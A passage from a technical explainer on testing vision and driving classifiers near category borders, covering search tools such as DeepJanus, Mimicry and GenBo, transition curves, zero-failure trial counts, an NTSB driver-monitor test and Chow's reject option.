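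Bisection finds one change of output and can miss others. Suppose the classifier also outputs "cyclist" between 15 and 24 degrees. The tests at 45 and 22.5 degrees both give "cyclist", so the search continues below 22.5 degrees and ends near 15. It never tests the angles from 24 to 30 degrees, where the output is "pedestrian" again. Scanning every 5 degrees first takes 19 runs and detects any such stretch wider than 5 degrees. The tester can then bisect at each change.

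Photographs have no angle to adjust, so a tool that searches between two of them needs a way to make realistic intermediate images. Averaging the pixels of a pedestrian photograph and a cyclist photograph gives a double exposure rather than a person getting on a bicycle.

### DeepJanus: moving the lines of a drawing

*Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) describes DeepJanus, an influential early tool. Instead of editing the pixels of a handwritten digit directly, DeepJanus converts the digit into smooth curves, moves one of the points that control them, and turns the result back into an image. If the movement is small, the result still looks like handwriting.

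The search starts with two copies of a digit that the classifier reads correctly and alters one of them. For each image, DeepJanus calculates a margin $m$, which is the classifier's confidence in the right digit minus its highest confidence in any other. The margin is positive when the classifier is right. The search then tries to minimise

$$f_2 = \begin{cases} m_1 m_2 & \text{if } m_1 m_2 > 0 \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

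If the margins are 0.4 and 0.1, $f_2$ is 0.04. If the next alteration lowers the second margin to −0.1, the product becomes negative, $f_2$ drops to −1, and the two images are on opposite sides of the border. Two negative margins have a positive product, so a pair also scores badly if the classifier gets both images wrong. This makes the search less likely to go far past the border.

Another score rewards pairs of images that are similar to each other but different from the pairs already found. Riccio and Tonella added the reward for difference because preliminary searches without it got stuck in a tiny part of the border.

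The evaluation used two digit classifiers, one 99.1% accurate and one 84.3%, with ten searches for each. The measure of success was whether the tool could distinguish the two, since a better classifier should tolerate larger changes before it fails. The average distance between the misread digits and a clean reference digit was 10.60 for the better classifier and 10.33 for the poorer one, a statistically significant difference of only 2.6%. The baseline, DLFuzz, which alters pixels directly, gave 9.89 and 9.98, which are not significantly different.

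The same method worked on a simulated lane-keeping car, with the curves now describing a road. Each pair is two similar roads, and the car stays in its lane on only one of them. Riccio and Tonella trained a good version of the car on 30 varied roads and a poor version on a single, regularly winding one. They checked the roads that caused failures against American highway guidelines, which recommend a curve radius of at least 47 feet (14.3 metres) at the car's speed of 15 mph. Only 1 of the 142 roads on which the good version failed met the guidelines, compared with 56 of 229 for the poor version.

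### Mimicry: mixing the features of two images

Curves can describe digits and roads but not photographs of people. Weißl and colleagues' tool, Mimicry, instead uses StyleGAN, a neural network that learns from a collection of images to generate new ones. StyleGAN represents each image as several layers of numbers. The first layers mostly control shape and perspective, the middle ones texture and finer structure, and the last ones colour.

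Mimicry generates an image in the starting category, runs the classifier on it and takes the category with the second-highest score as the target. It then generates an image of the target category and mixes the two, layer by layer:

$$w'_l = \kappa_l\, w_l + (1-\kappa_l)\, t_l,$$

where $w_l$ and $t_l$ are the numbers in layer $l$ of the starting and target images, and $\kappa_l$ is the share that comes from the starting image. If $\kappa_l$ is 1 for the shape layers and 0 for the colour layers, the result has the shape of the first image and the colours of the second. An optimiser adjusts the shares until the two categories have nearly equal scores. The target can change along the way if a border with another category turns out to be closer.

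Weißl and colleagues tested Mimicry on classifiers for five image collections: handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers, CIFAR-10 and ten ImageNet categories of fish and birds. They compared it with DeepJanus, which could handle only the first three, and with Sinvad, an older image-generating tool with less control over separate features. Each tool could run the classifier up to 15,000 times per test image. Mimicry got significantly closer to an exact tie between two categories in every comparison except the one with Sinvad on handwritten digits.

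Some searches ended at a border that didn't involve the starting category, so they were wasted for a tester who wants to examine one particular border. This happened in at most 7% of Mimicry's searches on any collection, compared with highs of 28% for DeepJanus, on house numbers, and 59% for Sinvad, on ImageNet.

Mimicry is slow, however. One search took about 80 seconds on the smaller images and 413 seconds on the ImageNet images, where Sinvad took 8 seconds. At 413 seconds each, running ten searches for every pair of 28 categories would take 18 days on the same hardware, which is another reason to rank the pairs first.

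The largest images in these tests were only 128 pixels wide. The generator also needs many examples of each category, and few datasets have many images of wheelchair users or scooter riders. Weißl and colleagues suggest replacing StyleGAN with newer generators, such as diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step. Even with more convincing images, a tester would still have to check which category each one shows.

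### Searching for traffic signs that fail

A related search looks for any failure within a category rather than for a tie between two. In *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, Speth, Jasper and colleagues trained a generator on 43 categories of German traffic sign. It produces an image from a category and 16 numbers, which come to represent properties such as brightness and size. The search starts with random numbers and adjusts them, within a fixed range, to make the classifier misclassify the image. It needs access to the network's internals to calculate which adjustments help, while Mimicry needs only the scores.

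One of the classifiers was 98.9% accurate on ordinary test images but misclassified 44% of the signs from the search. It misclassified only 1.7% of the signs from the baseline, in which the numbers stayed random. A simpler network misclassified 76% of the signs from the search and 7.8% of those from the baseline.

With the simpler network, the search produced errors on 2.6% of "no entry" signs, 16% of stop signs and nearly 100% of signs warning of bicycles. The network tended to fail more often on signs with fewer training images. The training set had 270 images of the bicycle sign, compared with 1,110 of "no entry". A developer could use these error rates to decide which images to collect next.

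These rates depend on the generator. Speth and colleagues count an error whenever the classifier doesn't output the category that the generator was set to produce, so an error would count even if the sign were too distorted for anyone to read. When they trained the same kind of generator on photographs from 100 everyday categories, its images were too blurred to use.

### GenBo: where the driving starts to fail

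Wrong labels often have no effect on what a car does, so a search can also look for the border between successful and failed driving. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) presents GenBo, a tool that keeps the track and weather fixed and changes a simulated car's starting position, direction and speed. It begins with two similar starts from which the car stays in its lane, and makes both progressively harder by moving the car off centre, turning it away from the road's direction or increasing its speed. It then bisects this sequence to find two similar starts, one that leads to success and one that leads to failure. In one such pair, the car has the same position and direction in both starts, but it succeeds at about 24 km/h and leaves the road at about 27 km/h.

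A run counts as a success if the car stays in its lane for 12.5 seconds. The baseline was an evolutionary search that repeatedly alters the start and keeps whichever version makes the car stray further from the centre of the lane. Biagiola and Tonella tested four versions of one driving network, saved at different stages of training, and an autopilot with exact knowledge of the track. They ran each search nine times, and the table gives the average number of border pairs per search.

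| Driver | GenBo | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Network, least trained | 10.7 | 5.2 |
| Network, second stage | 7.8 | 2.1 |
| Network, third stage | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| Network, fully trained | 5.9 | 0.8 |
| Autopilot | 1.3 | 0 |

The simulator's behaviour varied between runs, so the same start near the border could succeed in one run and fail in the next. GenBo therefore ran each candidate pair three times and kept it if it was a border pair in at least two. Biagiola and Tonella later ran each surviving pair ten more times and analysed those that were border pairs at least once. This rule is lenient because it admits pairs that were border pairs in only one of the ten runs.

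Border pairs were also useful for training. Biagiola and Tonella had the autopilot drive from the starts where the network failed, added these recordings to the training data and retrained the two best networks. On eight new tracks, the networks' average success rates rose from 8.8% to 32.8% and from 18.8% to 32.5%. Pairs from the baseline search raised them only to 22.8% and 19.5%. Even so, both networks failed every time on some of the tracks.

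GenBo's border separates staying in a lane from leaving it, and so far doesn't involve pedestrians or cyclists. But a tester could use the same method at a category border by placing a cyclist ahead of the car, turning her bicycle step by step and recording whether the car keeps a required distance. The car's action may become unsafe at a very different angle from the one where the classifier's label changes. This search is slower than one that uses single images, because every step needs a full driving simulation.

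### Selecting border cases from unlabelled recordings

A company with thousands of hours of recordings probably already has many border cases, but nobody has labelled them. Labelling is expensive, so testers often let the classifier's own uncertainty determine which inputs to label first. DeepGini, a common method, scores each input by

$$1 - \sum_i p_i^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the classifier's probability for category $i$. An input with probabilities of 0.48 for pedestrian, 0.45 for cyclist and 0.07 for background scores 0.56, while one with 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 scores 0.04. The score doesn't depend on which categories are involved. Swapping the figures for cyclist and background would also give 0.56, although that input lies near a different border. To find cases between pedestrian and cyclist, a tester should take the objects for which these are the two leading categories and sort them by the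 gap between the two scores.

*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 selection methods on images, text and Android apps. Each method selected between 50 and 200 inputs for labelling, with an average of 125. The researchers counted the classifier's errors on these inputs and checked how closely its accuracy on them matched its accuracy on the whole test set. These are the averages for four of the methods over 22 classification tests.

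| How the method selects inputs | Errors found among 125 inputs | Gap between estimated and true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 16 | 2 points |
| Highest uncertainty (DeepGini) | 59 | 36 points |
| Greatest distance from the training data | 105 | 73 points |
| Most network units activated | 9 | 14 points |

The last method, neuron coverage, copies an idea from ordinary software testing, where testers try to run every line of a program at least once. It found fewer errors than random selection. Guo and colleagues reviewed 89 papers on coverage-guided testing and list the relationship between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

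Methods that are good at finding errors give poor estimates of accuracy because they deliberately select an unusual sample. One digit classifier in the comparison was 98.7% accurate on 10,000 images, making about 130 errors. With an average of 125 labels, DeepGini found 51 of these errors and random selection found one. But a team that assumed DeepGini's selection was typical would conclude that the classifier was only 59% accurate. Testers should therefore keep a separate random sample for estimating accuracy.

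Many errors can also come from few causes. Zhang and colleagues grouped similar errors into clusters and treated each cluster as one fault. For a simple classifier of film reviews, selecting inputs by their distance from the training data found 123 errors in two clusters, while random selection found 21 errors in four. In a road dataset, a similar method might return a hundred views of the same kind of cyclist. DeepGini also misses people whom the classifier confidently mislabels.

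### Which category does the generated image show?

A tool that alters a recorded image of a cyclist can turn the cyclist into something else, so testers can ask people what they see in the altered image. If people still see the original category but the classifier outputs another, the classifier is wrong. If people also see the new category, the tool has changed the object and the classifier is right. If people split between the two categories, the image is a border case. If most people recognise no category, the tester should discard the image.

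Riccio and Tonella tested two classifiers and, for each classifier, showed people 90 altered digits that it had misclassified. People still read the original digit in 69 of the images for the better classifier, which had 99.1% accuracy, and in 82 for the poorer one. They rated their confidence on a scale from −2 to 2, and their average for these readable digits was 0.46 for the better classifier and 1.52 for the poorer one. This suggests that the better classifier fails closer to the point where people hesitate too.

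Only one person judged each of these digits, so the study can't show which ones would divide opinion. If an image divides people evenly, three judges will all agree by chance 25% of the time, and five judges 6% of the time. Finding border cases therefore requires several judges per image.

Weißl and colleagues asked about 20 people per image collection to select every category they could recognise in the generated images. The percentages below are from that study.

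| Collection and tool | Original category | Target category | Any listed category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, DeepJanus | 69.0% | 9.0% | 83.0% |
| Handwritten digits, Mimicry | 46.0% | 42.2% | 96.5% |
| House numbers, DeepJanus | 32.8% | 7.8% | 79.0% |
| House numbers, Mimicry | 24.0% | 32.5% | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Mimicry | 47.0% | 8.9% | 80.3% |
| ImageNet, Mimicry | 18.8% | 6.4% | 71.1% |

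DeepJanus is the better choice for finding clear errors in digits, because people usually still see the original digit after the classifier's output has changed. Mimicry's house numbers looked like the target digit more often than like the original, so a tester who counted every change of output on them as a failure would penalise the classifier for many correct answers.

Mimicry's near-even split on handwritten digits is an average. It could mean that each image divided people, which is what a tester of border cases wants, or that half of the images clearly showed one digit and half the other. Testers need the answers for each image to tell which happened. The same check applies to images that a tool makes ambiguous on purpose, such as the digits Weiss and colleagues used to compare monitors.

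The result is less encouraging on ImageNet, where people recognised some listed category in 71% of cases but the original or target category in only about 25%. In nearly half of cases, they saw only other categories. A near tie between two of the classifier's scores is therefore weak evidence that a person would see either category in the image.

Human judgements are expensive, and Weißl and colleagues suggest that large language models might support them. Such a model could perhaps remove the obviously unusable images, but it may have learned from photographs similar to the classifier's and make the same mistakes, so it can't replace people on the images that matter most. A physical rule is a better substitute where one exists. The minimum curve radius served this purpose for roads, and a simulator records whether a rider's foot is on the ground.

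### When a search finds no failure

GenBo found an average of 1.3 border pairs per search for the autopilot, while the baseline found none in nine attempts. A team using only the baseline would have recorded no failures for an autopilot that does fail, so an empty result depends on the search method as well as the system.

The failures a search can find also depend on what the tool can change. DeepJanus moves the lines of a digit, so it can't be used to discover that a classifier fails on faint ink. A simulator that can turn a bicycle but can't add rain won't reveal a failure that requires both. Even among the inputs a tool can produce, a search may miss failures because it stops too early or starts from inputs that are all alike. Finding no failure shows only that the search didn't reach one with this tool, these starting inputs and this amount of computing time.

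A search that finds no failures is more informative if the same method has been tested on a classifier with a known fault. Speth and colleagues tested their method this way, using a deliberately faulty traffic-sign classifier. A team interested in cyclists could remove every image of a person pushing a bicycle from the training data, retrain the classifier, confirm on real images that it now fails on such people, and then run the search. If the search misses this weakness, finding no failures in the original classifier is very little evidence that it has none.

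A search for errors doesn't give the failure rate on the road, whether or not it finds any. If a search produces errors on 44% of generated signs, a car won't necessarily misread 44% of real ones, because the search is designed to find errors. For the same reason, a thousand searches without a failure can't be treated statistically as a thousand randomly chosen border cases without one.

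## Measuring how a classifier changes from one category to the other

A bisection search can find two views of a cyclist, less than one degree apart, that a classifier puts in different categories. But the result applies to one rider in one scene. If the rider wore a different coat or the sun were lower, the output might change at 22 or 38 degrees instead of 30. To learn how the classifier behaves on a street, a tester has to measure how its output changes in many scenes.

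### The transition curve

A transition curve shows the probability that the classifier outputs the second category as the tester changes one property step by step. For the turning cyclist, the property is her angle to the camera and the second category is "cyclist". At each angle, the tester repeats the run with different riders, clothing, backgrounds and light, and records how often the classifier outputs "cyclist". These variations make the curve gradual. If the tester repeated an identical simulated scene at each angle, the share of "cyclist" outputs would jump from 0 to 100% at a single angle.

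A common choice for the fitted curve is the logistic function,

$$P(B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x - x_{50})/s}},$$

where $x$ is the property, $x_{50}$ is the value at which the classifier outputs B half the time, and $s$ determines how gradual the change is. Solving for $x$ gives the point where the curve reaches a probability $p$:

$$x = x_{50} + s \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

For $p = 0.95$, the fraction is 19 and its logarithm is 2.944, and for $p = 0.05$, the logarithm is −2.944. The distance between the two points is therefore $2 \times 2.944\,s$, or about $5.9s$.

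The following data are invented. The tester ran 40 different scenes at each of seven angles.

| Angle | Output "cyclist" | Share | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 2 of 40 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 20° | 5 of 40 | 12.5% | 12.4% |
| 25° | 11 of 40 | 27.5% | 27.4% |
| 30° | 20 of 40 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 35° | 29 of 40 | 72.5% | 72.6% |
| 40° | 35 of 40 | 87.5% | 87.6% |
| 45° | 38 of 40 | 95.0% | 94.9% |

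The best fit has $x_{50}$ = 30 degrees and $s$ = 5.1 degrees, so the curve rises from 5% to 95% between about 15 and 45 degrees, a width of about 30 degrees. The 95% confidence interval for the width runs from about 25 to 39 degrees, while the interval for $x_{50}$ runs from 28.4 to 31.6, even though real data would scatter more around the curve than these numbers do. Measuring the width well therefore takes far more runs than measuring the midpoint.

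A narrow transition isn't necessarily good. The woman is a cyclist at every angle, so a classifier that switched sharply at 60 degrees would have a very small $s$ but make more errors than this one. The tester should therefore report both numbers. For a person getting on a bicycle, the right answer changes along the way, and the tester can compare $x_{50}$ with the point where the labelling rule switches. If people disagree about the intermediate stages, the tester can also plot the share of people who answer "cyclist" on the same axes. A classifier whose curve is much steeper than the human curve gives consistent answers on images that people find doubtful.

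### Yes-or-no tests in the laboratory

Medical laboratories have a similar problem with tests that report only positive or negative, although the concentration of the substance varies continuously. Westgard and Westgard (2021) explain the usual measure in *Validation of Performance of Qualitative Tests*. C50 is the concentration at which 50% of results are positive, and C5 and C95 are defined the same way for 5% and 95%. The interval from C5 to C95 corresponds to the distance of $5.9s$ on a logistic curve.

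To check a claimed interval, a laboratory prepares three solutions: one at C50, one 20% weaker and one 20% stronger. It analyses each solution 20 to 40 times over five days to include some day-to-day variation. About half the results at C50 should be positive. If the whole interval lies within 20% of C50, the weaker solution should give at most 5% positives and the stronger one at least 95%, allowing for chance.

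With so few repeats, chance strongly affects the result. According to Westgard and Westgard, 20 repeats should give 6 to 14 positives if the true share is 50% and 1 to 9 if it is 25%, so a result of 8 fits both. With 40 repeats, the ranges are 14 to 26 and 5 to 15, which barely overlap. For the same reason, a tester who runs a classifier on 20 scenes at one angle often can't tell whether it finds the cyclist half the time or a quarter of the time.

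*Evaluation of Qualitative, Binary Output Examination Performance* (Budd and De Vore, 2023) sets out the current version of this practice. It is the third edition of EP12, a guideline from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), and covers the estimation of C5 and C95, but only for tests with exactly two possible outputs. CLSI's companion guide for laboratories that verify a test also excludes tests with an "equivocal zone", in which the result is neither positive nor negative.

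Most road classifiers have more than two categories. As the cyclist turns, the output might change from "pedestrian" to "scooter rider" and then to "cyclist". A tester who plots only the share of "cyclist" outputs would miss the category in between, so it is better to plot one curve for each output that occurs.

### The largest crack an inspection can miss

Aircraft engineers plot the probability that an inspection finds a crack against the crack's size. The standard American guidance is the Department of Defense handbook MIL-HDBK-1823A, *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009). Its stated aim is to find the largest crack that an inspection can miss, rather than the smallest it can find.

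The handbook's main measure, a90/95, is a cautious estimate of a90, the size at which an inspection finds 90% of cracks. An ordinary estimate of a90 from a limited experiment is too small about half the time, so a90/95 is the upper end of a confidence range, calculated to exceed the true a90 in 95% of similar experiments. In the invented cyclist data, the classifier outputs "cyclist" 90% of the time at about 41 degrees, but a designer who wanted to rely on it would use the equivalent of a90/95, which is about 44 degrees.

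The laboratory measures, C5 and C95, describe the whole unstable interval, while the inspection measure, a90/95, sets a conservative limit on one kind of mistake. A single limit is enough for the turning cyclist because "pedestrian" is always the wrong label. For a person getting on a bicycle, both mistakes can be dangerous, so the tester needs a limit at each end of the transition.

For inspections that record only a hit or a miss, the handbook recommends at least 60 sites with flaws, and notes that 120 give a considerably more precise result. It also recommends at least three times as many sites without flaws, to measure false alarms. Cracks that the inspection always finds or always misses add little information, so most of the crack sizes should lie where the curve rises. Similarly, runs with the cyclist at 80 degrees would help little in locating a transition between 15 and 45 degrees.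 The handbook also warns against using only the best inspector, and against letting inspectors become familiar with the test pieces. For a classifier, the second warning means keeping the test inputs out of training and tuning.

An example in the handbook shows the danger of pooling unlike data. Engineers inspected four engine disks and fitted a single curve to all the results, which gave an a90/95 of 132 thousandths of an inch (3.4 mm). An analysis that allowed for differences between the disks gave 788 thousandths (20 mm). The average curve was the same in both analyses, but it represented none of the four disks, so it was a poor guide to the next one. A tester who pools results from four riders could make the same mistake. Fitting a separate curve for each rider would show whether, for example, the classifier labels a child on a small bicycle a "cyclist" only at a much larger angle.

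The method also needs a property that the tester can measure, and two targets with the same measurement should produce similar responses. Angle, distance and the fraction of a body that is hidden are reasonable candidates, but how much a person looks like a cyclist is not. The mixing weights in an image generator such as Mimicry are also doubtful, because equal changes in the weights can change the picture by very different amounts.

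Statistical Engineering's *mh1823 Algorithms*, a description of the handbook's software, warns that the standard model assumes a curve that runs from 0 to 1. Random misses unrelated to size break this assumption, and the software may then produce a wrong answer. Classifier errors could easily do the same. If long coats cause errors in 8% of scenes at every angle, the true curve levels off at 92%, and a fitted logistic curve may give a 95% point that the classifier never reaches. A classifier that switches back to "pedestrian" partway through the turn also breaks the assumption. Plotting the observed shares next to the fitted curve usually reveals both problems.

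The choice of curve matters most in the tails. For one set of crack data in the handbook, using the logarithm of size instead of size moves a90/95 from 0.197 to 0.211 inches, and the handbook cautions engineers against trying different models until one gives the smallest value. The effect can be much larger further out. In the cyclist example, the logistic curve predicts an error rate of 0.29% at 60 degrees, while an S-shaped curve based on the normal distribution, drawn through the same 5% and 95% points, predicts 0.05%. The tester has no data beyond 45 degrees, so the experiment doesn't favour either figure. Claims about such low error rates require direct trials at those angles.

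### 299 trials without a failure

Suppose a team wants to show that its classifier mislabels fewer than 1% of cyclists at angles of 60 degrees or more. It tests $n$ randomly chosen cyclists from this group, and the classifier gets them all right. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a result would be $0.99^n$. For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} = 298.1,$$

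and the team needs 299 trials. The same calculation gives the number for other error rates.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

NASA's point-estimate method for inspecting critical metal parts of crewed spacecraft uses the smallest of these numbers, requiring at least 29 flawed specimens. In a similar example from the Department of Defense's handbook, no false alarms in 150 opportunities supports a false-alarm rate of no more than about 2%.

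A single failure raises the number of trials required for a 1% limit from 299 to 473. A good classifier can also fail the test by bad luck. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without an error, and even at 0.1% the chance is 74%. If a team repeats a failed test with new samples until the classifier passes, it has to count every attempt, because a classifier with an error rate of exactly 1% has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

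The trials also have to be independent. Department of Defense guidance describes two results as independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. Adjacent video frames are far from independent. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second contain 300 frames, but they all show the same rider in the same coat on the same street, and a classifier that labels one frame correctly will probably label the next correctly too.

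A standard formula estimates how many independent trials a clustered sample is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

Here $n$ is the total number of frames, $m$ is the number of frames per rider, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results for two frames of the same rider. If the team records 30 riders for ten frames each and $\rho$ is 0.5, the 300 frames provide as much information as about 55 independent trials. If the classifier makes no errors on them, the team can rule out only error rates above 5.3%. If $\rho$ is 1, the frames provide only as much information as 30 trials, and the limit rises to 9.5%.

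If the classifier makes no errors, the team can't estimate $\rho$ because the data contain no information about how errors cluster. Counting riders instead of frames is more cautious, but even different riders aren't fully independent if the team films them all on one street in one afternoon.

### Accuracy, direction and flicker

A transition curve describes one property at a time. Testers need summary measures for border cases that differ in many ways, such as recordings of people with bicycles. The simplest is slice accuracy, the share of correct outputs in one slice of the test data. The following invented slice contains 300 pedestrians pushing bicycles and 100 slow cyclists.

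| | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians labelled "cyclist" | 30 of 300 (10%) | 57 of 300 (19%) |
| Cyclists labelled "pedestrian" | 30 of 100 (30%) | 3 of 100 (3%) |
| Slice accuracy | 85% | 85% |

The two classifiers have the same slice accuracy but make very different mistakes. Their accuracy also depends on the ratio of pedestrians to cyclists in the slice. With equal numbers of each, it would be 80% for the first classifier and 89% for the second.

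The percentages in the first two rows are directional confusion rates, the share of one category that the classifier mistakes for another. They don't change with the mix of categories. A planner receives only the classifier's output, so its designers also need to know how often a given output is wrong, which does depend on the mix. For Classifier 1, 30 of the 100 "cyclist" outputs in the slice are pedestrians. On a street with ten such pedestrians for every slow cyclist, the same confusion rates would make 59% of the "cyclist" outputs wrong.

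Confusion rates require an agreed label for each person, so they leave out people whose category is in dispute. They also don't show how the errors are spread over time. If a classifier labels a cyclist "pedestrian" in 20 of the 100 frames in a ten-second recording, the confusion rate is 20% whether the errors form a single two-second stretch or occur in 20 separate frames.

The flicker rate, the number of label changes per second of tracking, distinguishes the two recordings. The first has two changes, a rate of 0.2, and the second has 40, a rate of 4. The second recording would be worse for software like that in the Tempe crash, while the first would be worse for a tracker that matches objects by position.

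Calculating the flicker rate requires no human labels, so a company can do it for all its recordings. But a classifier that keeps giving the same wrong label, like the one in Tempe while it kept the label "bicycle", has a flicker rate of zero. Developers can lower the rate by making the software output the most common label of the past second, but this delays the correct change when a cyclist gets off the bicycle. The tester should therefore also measure that delay and record the frame rate, since a camera that takes more frames per second can capture more changes.

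Disagreement between models is another measure that needs no labels. Vassilev and colleagues ran five detection models on their simulated approaches to a stop sign. At each distance, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the models' scores for "stop sign". Comparing the mean at the car's stopping distance with a threshold ties the measurement to the decision to stop. But a mean score of 0.6 doesn't imply that the models detect 60% of signs. The five models could also share a mistake, because they had all learned from the same photograph collection.

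### A phone in the line of sight

A driver monitor classifies where the driver is looking, so the border between two of its categories can be an actual line inside the car. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) includes a small test of such a border. The report covers two crashes in early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles, killing three people in total.

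In the Philadelphia crash, the monitor's data showed the driver looking towards the windshield for the last five seconds, yet she didn't react to the stopped cars. An image from two seconds before impact showed her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators wanted to know whether the monitor could classify a driver as watching the road while the driver was looking at a phone held there.

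They used a parked car of the same model and placed a driver in a similar position. The monitor divides the driver's view into zones, including "Front Windshield" and "Instruments". The investigators placed two markers just above the lower edge of the Front Windshield zone and two just below it, on the left and right. Each marker was 2.6 to 3.0 inches from the border. They chose this distance because the monitor's gaze estimate can be off by up to 4.1 degrees, and the driver's eyes were 36 inches from the border:

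$$36 \times \tan(4.1^\circ) \approx 2.6 \text{ inches}.$$

The driver looked at all four markers under three conditions: without a phone, with a phone held horizontally and with a phone held vertically. In the first condition he also looked at a marker on top of the steering wheel, and in the other two he also looked at the phone. This gave 15 fixations.

| Target | No phone | Phone horizontal | Phone vertical |
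|---|---|---|---|
| Above the border, left | Front Windshield | Front Windshield | Front Windshield |
| Above the border, right | Front Windshield | Front Windshield | Front Windshield |
| Below the border, left | Instruments | Alternated between the two | Instruments |
| Below the border, right | Instruments | Instruments | Instruments |
| Top of steering wheel, or phone | Instruments | Front Windshield | Front Windshield |

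The four markers were at least 2.6 inches from the border, where even the largest expected gaze error shouldn't change the category, so the test covered the area just outside the monitor's border region. The monitor steadily gave the right zone in 11 of the 12 marker fixations. The test doesn't show how wide the transition is, because the driver never looked at anything closer to the border.

The one alternating result is a case of border instability, because the output changed while the driver was looking at a single target. According to the NTSB, he had to move his head considerably to see the marker past the horizontal phone. The report's main text describes the monitor as accurate for gazes just below the windshield, and this exception appears only in the appendix.

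The two phone fixations show a different problem. The output didn't alternate, and "Front Windshield" may even have correctly described the direction of the driver's gaze. But the camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it can't detect a phone between the top of the wheel and the windshield. The category depends only on gaze direction, so more training images of gazes near the border wouldn't correct the problem. The monitor would need evidence of the phone itself, or its designers would have to stop treating "Front Windshield" as proof of attention to the road.

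This explanation is open to some doubt. Without a phone, the monitor classified a gaze at the top of the steering wheel as being in the Instruments zone. The phone covered that spot, and its height or the driver's posture evidently affected the result. A larger test could move a small marker and then a phone through the same series of heights, with several drivers and many repeats, and plot a transition curve for each object. If the curves matched, the definition of the category would be responsible. If the phone's curve were shifted, the phone or the driver's posture would also be affecting the gaze estimate.

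The San Antonio crash shows that accurate gaze categories may not be enough. In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and otherwise at the car's central screen. Each glance at the road reset the timer for the distraction alert. The category changed five times in those five seconds, a flicker rate of 1 per second, but the changes apparently reflected real eye movements. The fault lay in the alert rule, which counted a fraction of a second as renewed attention.

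The phone test used one driver, a man three inches taller than the woman in the crash, and took a single reading for each combination of target and condition. It shows that the monitor can misclassify a gaze at a phone as attention to the road, but not how often this happens. Even if the readings were independent, two errors in two phone fixations would be compatible with a true error rate as low as 22% at 95% confidence, and six correct readings above the border with a rate as high as 39%. NTSB appropriately concludes only that the monitor "would have permitted" the driver to use her phone in a distracting way without an alert.

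NTSB found several causes for each crash. In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired by alcohol, and cannabis may have worsened the impairment. She was also distracted, probably by her phone, because she relied too much on the automation and misused it. She was driving about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone, which Ford's system allowed. In San Antonio, the driver was distracted, probably by the navigation system, and relied too much on the automation. The car's failure to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle contributed, as did that vehicle's position in the middle of the highway. Neither statement of probable cause mentions the driver monitor, although NTSB criticises it in separate findings.

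## Choosing a safe action when the category is uncertain

Designers who have measured a border region know roughly how often their classifier will be wrong there, but the car still has to act when the next border case appears. Acting on the most probable category can be a poor choice, because some mistakes are far more harmful than others.

### The best category and the best action

Suppose a classifier assigns a 30% probability that a shape ahead is a pedestrian and a 70% probability that it is a shadow. Suppose also that ignoring a pedestrian has a loss of 100, braking for a shadow has a loss of 1, and the right action has a loss of 0. Ignoring the shape then has an expected loss of 0.30 × 100 = 30, while braking has an expected loss of 0.70 × 1 = 0.7, so the car should brake even though the shape is probably a shadow.

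If ignoring a pedestrian is 100 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, and the object is a pedestrian with probability $p$, the expected loss is $100p$ for ignoring it and $1-p$ for braking. The two are equal at $p = 1/101$, so braking is better when $p$ is above about 1%.

A third action is to slow down while looking again, which has a loss of 0.2 whatever the shape turns out to be. Slowing is better than ignoring the shape when $p$ is above 0.2% ($100p > 0.2$), and better than braking when $p$ is below 80% ($1-p > 0.2$).

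| Pedestrian probability | Ignore | Brake | Slow and look again | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.2 | Ignore |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.2 | Slow |
| 30% | 30 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Slow |
| 90% | 90 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Brake |

The fixed cost of 0.2 assumes that the second look always comes in time to avoid a collision. If the car still hits 1% of pedestrians when it only slows, the cost of slowing becomes $0.2 + p$, and braking becomes the better choice when $p$ is above 40% instead of 80%. The car should therefore brake at a lower $p$ when the object is closer, because there is less time for a second look.

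### Chow's reject option

A classifier can also decline to name a category. C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 when it should. Let every wrong category cost 1 and every refusal cost $c$. Naming category B costs $1-\eta$ on average, where $\eta$ is the probability of B, and naming A costs $\eta$. Refusing is therefore best when both exceed $c$:

$$c < \eta < 1-c.$$

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of $c = 0.2$, where the classifier names a category only if its probability is above 80%. With more than two categories, the classifier refuses when the highest probability is below $1-c$. The range from 0.2% to 80% in the driving example follows from the same reasoning with unequal penalties, where slowing corresponds to refusing.

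For the two bell curves with means of −2 and +2, the results for 10,000 inputs are as follows.

| Cost of refusing | Refusals | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| No refusals allowed | 0 | 227 |
| 0.2 | 397 | 95 |
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 31 |
| 0.01 | 1,965 | 8 |

The first 397 refusals prevent about one error for every three refusals, while the last 965 prevent one for every 42. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes these diminishing returns as a general feature of Chow's rule.

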